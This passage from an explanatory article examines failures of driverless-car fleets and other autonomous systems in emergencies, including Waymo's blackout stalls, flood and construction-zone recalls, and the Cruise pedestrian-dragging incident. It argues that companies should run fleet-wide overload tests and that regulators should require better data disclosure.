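The safeguards meant for emergencies also failed. When a fire started near Grant Avenue, the city twice sent messages asking driverless-car companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew. Twenty-one minutes after the first message, a dispatcher who had called Waymo's hotline for first responders was on hold. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line.

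### Why the helpers could not keep up

A few helpers can easily support a large fleet as long as the cars rarely need them. Suppose 400 cars share 10 helpers, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The helpers can then give 20 answers a minute, and the result depends on how often a moving car asks:

| Time between a moving car's requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
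| 80 minutes | 2 or 3 | 30 seconds |
| 16 minutes | 80 | 4 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 240 | 12 minutes |

Once every helper is busy, the number of stopped cars, B, rises until the cars still moving make only 20 requests a minute. If T is the time between a moving car's requests, this happens when

(400 − B) / T = 20

Halving T from 16 minutes to 8 triples the number of stopped cars. The real effect would be worse, because the formula leaves out congestion. A stopped car blocks the cars behind it, including others from the same fleet.

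This weakness can become harder to notice as a fleet grows. If requests arrive independently and the helpers handle an average of 4 at a time, a rare peak (three standard deviations above the average) is 10, or 2.5 times the average. With an average of 100, such a peak is 130, only 1.3 times the average. A company that planned its staffing from ordinary data could therefore run a larger fleet with proportionally less spare capacity. But requests are not independent in a blackout, because hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason.

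KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote helpers for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. But according to SFCTA's summary of the same city hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of helpers to cars in operation. A Waymo manager said at the hearing that the company analyses demand in detail and can add helpers to match it, but it evidently did not do so fast enough in December.

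More helpers might not have been enough. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't reach a helper. Lightsource quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that poor local connectivity delayed some confirmations, but in a later filing the company attributed the slow replies to the number of requests. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

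According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the helpers treat each car separately.

### A blackout test without a blackout

A test with one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well. Repeating it 59 times would not have revealed the problem, because no other cars would have needed the helpers at the same time. To find it, Waymo's testers had to put the whole fleet, its helpers and its hotline under load together.

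They could have done this without a real blackout by simulating one with several hundred cars, sending the cars' requests to a real shift of helpers, and increasing the number of dark signals until the average reply took more than a minute. This would have given the breaking point. Going past it would have shown how long a car stands in its lane without an answer, how soon somebody notices the backlog, and whether the hotline still works.

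The test should also include the other effects of a power cut, such as a closed depot and the loss of mobile signal in some streets. A system that passes separate tests for a surge in requests, a lost connection and a closed depot could still have the same trouble in a real blackout, when all three can happen together.

SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Companies would test the plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency, and on the road if an agency asks. A tabletop exercise could reveal that nobody has the authority to suspend the service quickly. It is less likely to show how long the queue would be, so it makes sense to use a simulation as well.

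Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should shorten the 55-minute delay. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. In the example above, cutting requests from one every 16 minutes to one every 80 minutes would reduce the number of stopped cars from 80 to 2 or 3.

The marking needs its own tests because it removes a check that Waymo added out of caution. If the software treats dark signals as likely, it might be quicker to classify a working signal as dark when the sun is behind it. Both changes apply only to dark signals, but other events can also stop a fleet.

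### Fireworks, crowds and flat batteries

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people were in the area of San Francisco's fireworks show, according to a statement by Mayor Daniel Lurie quoted in Gazetteer SF. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the traffic afterwards, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Nobody was injured.

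SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos waiting behind a disabled one at a junction instead of driving round it. Human drivers further back took a while to work out that they had to overtake. At least two of the company's cars also drove through lit fireworks that night, and an empty one caught fire.

Traffic signals were not the problem this time, so marking a blackout region would have helped little. As in December, many cars were in one place and one stopped car could hold up the rest. This event was much easier to prepare for because everybody knew the date. Testers could have simulated a full car park with closed exits and cars that arrived with little charge. If a waiting car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, 9 kilowatt-hours of charge will last three hours. The car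 then needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion. It also told KQED (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026) that it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup games. This is some evidence that crowds alone don't stop the cars, but it is weak without figures for how many cars were there and how long they waited. Lurie wrote to the state's transport secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He wants companies to prove before deployment that they can cope with crowds and changed traffic patterns.

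### Floodwater and traffic cones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on an impassable road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, but it only slowed down and kept driving. Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which says that on faster roads its cars could slow down for potentially impassable water without stopping. Because the car did detect the water, a test that scored only detection would have missed this defect.

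On 20 April, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It also recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. If those cars drove into the water after 20 April, the new limits were too loose.

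Waymo's trouble with construction zones has lasted longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

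These reasons require different tests. Testers can check recognition by varying the signs, cones and lighting, but a car could pass all of those tests and still fail when there is a second hazard. To check priorities, testers have to put one beside the cones, such as a lorry drifting towards the car, and see whether the car escapes into the closed lane.

Waymo decided on a recall in June, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the next day a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected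 the problem.

The update may still have helped. Waymo listed 13 entries into construction zones in April and May, and the DMV cited three in November. But nobody has published how many construction zones the cars passed correctly in either period. Seven of the 13 entries happened on the same day in the same region, so they probably weren't all independent failures.

### What the crash record can and cannot settle

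Waymo's safety data cover about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. They show 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction that implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were down by 82%.

These are the company's own figures, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand.

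If the figures are roughly right, the serious crashes avoided outweigh the known harm from the blackout, which is a good reason not to judge the whole service by that one evening. But a crash rate per mile barely reflects failures like those in the blackout, because a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes adds no crashes or miles to the data.

Waymo's 271 million miles also provide little evidence about rare events that affect a whole city. They amount to roughly one trial of a blackout on the scale of December's. An earthquake could bring down the mobile network, close roads and start fires at the same time, and Waymo's record contains no comparable event in San Francisco.

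### Phone lines, fines and proof

Regulators have so far concentrated on keeping driverless cars from obstructing first responders. California's AB 1777 gave companies until July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. That month, NHTSA told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other responders. According to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, the agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are edge cases and asked for solutions by the end of July.

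Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* describes a further state law, SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028. The law will penalize companies whose cars block responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. Companies will also need local technicians who can come to the scene, and during a system-wide failure they must tell local authorities where their vehicles are.

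The penalty sets a weak standard, because half an hour is a long time for a patient in an ambulance. The law's requirement to report response times may be more useful, because it should produce some of the data that San Francisco lacked. None of the provisions Engadget lists requires a company to test how its whole fleet would respond to an emergency before one happens.

After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should go further and demand "some sort of proof" that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly, according to LexisNexis. Companies can't wait for an earthquake to prove this, but they could show the results of an overload test, including the point at which their system could no longer handle the load.

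### A false landing, a misread collision and two boats

Other accidents began with a fault or an incorrect assessment of what had happened, and an automatic response then made things worse or failed to help.

| Accident | Trigger | Detection | Response | Tested beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon drones, December 2024 | False height readings after a software update | The software registered a landing | Cut the motors about 200 feet up | Both crashed on test flights |
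| Cruise robotaxi, October 2023 | A pedestrian, hit by another car, landed in its path | The software registered a side impact | Pulled over with the pedestrian underneath | Unclear |
| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | One boat stalled during a trial | Unclear | A second boat ran into it | The collision happened during a test |

Testers could have safely exposed the fault in Amazon's updated software by feeding it a false ground reading while a simulated drone was cruising. A test that began with a real landing would have missed the fault, because a drone on the ground should switch off its motors. To save the second drone, someone would have had to ground the fleet in the four minutes between the crashes.

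On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it applied its rule for clearing the road and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The software detected the collision but misidentified it, then chose a response suited to a minor scrape. Testers could reproduce the situation by placing a dummy under the car and checking that the car stays still. A crash-avoidance test that ends at impact would miss what the car does next, which was the most harmful part of this accident. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later in the month of the accident, ending what The Frisc calls a 16-month run in San Francisco. Cruise also recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after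 a collision.

The evidence on the Navy's boats is weaker because the public account comes mainly from an August 2025 Reuters report that relied on unnamed sources and video. During a trial off California, one boat stalled and another hit its side and went over its deck. In an accident weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. The sources blamed software failures and human error.

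If that account is right, the boat under tow only appeared to be in a safe state. The crew needed a way to prevent any command from starting its engines, such as a physical switch. Testing that switch would require sending a false start command to the boat during the tow, preferably with nobody aboard the towing boat.

### Recoveries nobody reports

Incident records contain failures that somebody noticed and usually omit successful recoveries, such as a drone switching to its spare satellite receiver and delivering the parcel. Waymo's count of 7,000 dark traffic signals is a rare exception, but it came from the company itself after a public failure. Waymo has not given comparable figures for the smaller outages in which it says its approach worked.

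Nobody can calculate a recovery probability without data on the successes. The share of long stops that ended with the car driving on, 96%, can't serve as one because it would count a car that blocked a street for 40 minutes before leaving as a success. Calculating a useful figure would require the length and location of each stop. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides by the City and County of San Francisco, reports that Cruise did not disclose the length of its unexpected stops either, and puts them at anything from minutes to hours.

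Accident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many miles a company drives. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes recorded in California by 19 November, or 94%. A company exactly as safe as its rivals would have that share of the crashes if it drove 94% of the miles. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

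Exposure to a particular condition should be measured by how often the cars meet it, not by miles driven. Three entries into construction zones would be a failure rate of 1% if the cars had met 300 zones, but 0.01% if they had met 30,000. A regulator needs to know how many zones the cars met to tell whether a fix has worked.

Companies also have a lot of control over what becomes public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in early January 2026 that Waymo still would not say how many cars had stalled. The company had claimed that the data were confidential, then voluntarily released the totals three weeks later but kept the claim for other data. Markey (2026), a US senator's letter to NHTSA, reports that driverless-car companies refused to disclose how often remote helpers step in. Cruise later admitted that it had even given NHTSA a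 false report, which left out the dragging of the pedestrian.

Public agencies' records can also be incomplete. SFMTA says its records greatly understate the disruption to transit in December because staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. Records may therefore be least complete for the worst events.

Before the blackout, Waymo's engineers would have had a long list of possible emergencies and a response that had worked in smaller outages. The risk of cars queuing for helpers is easier to see in hindsight, and it would be unfair to blame the engineers for every emergency they hadn't yet tested.

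City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency on 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, according to SFMTA. Those calls gave Waymo good reason to test the hotline under load. It probably knew enough to test the helpers as well, since it had already prepared the cars for dark traffic signals and a power cut rarely darkens just one. Investigators could judge such cases more fairly if companies kept dated lists of the hazards they had considered and the tests they had decided not to run.
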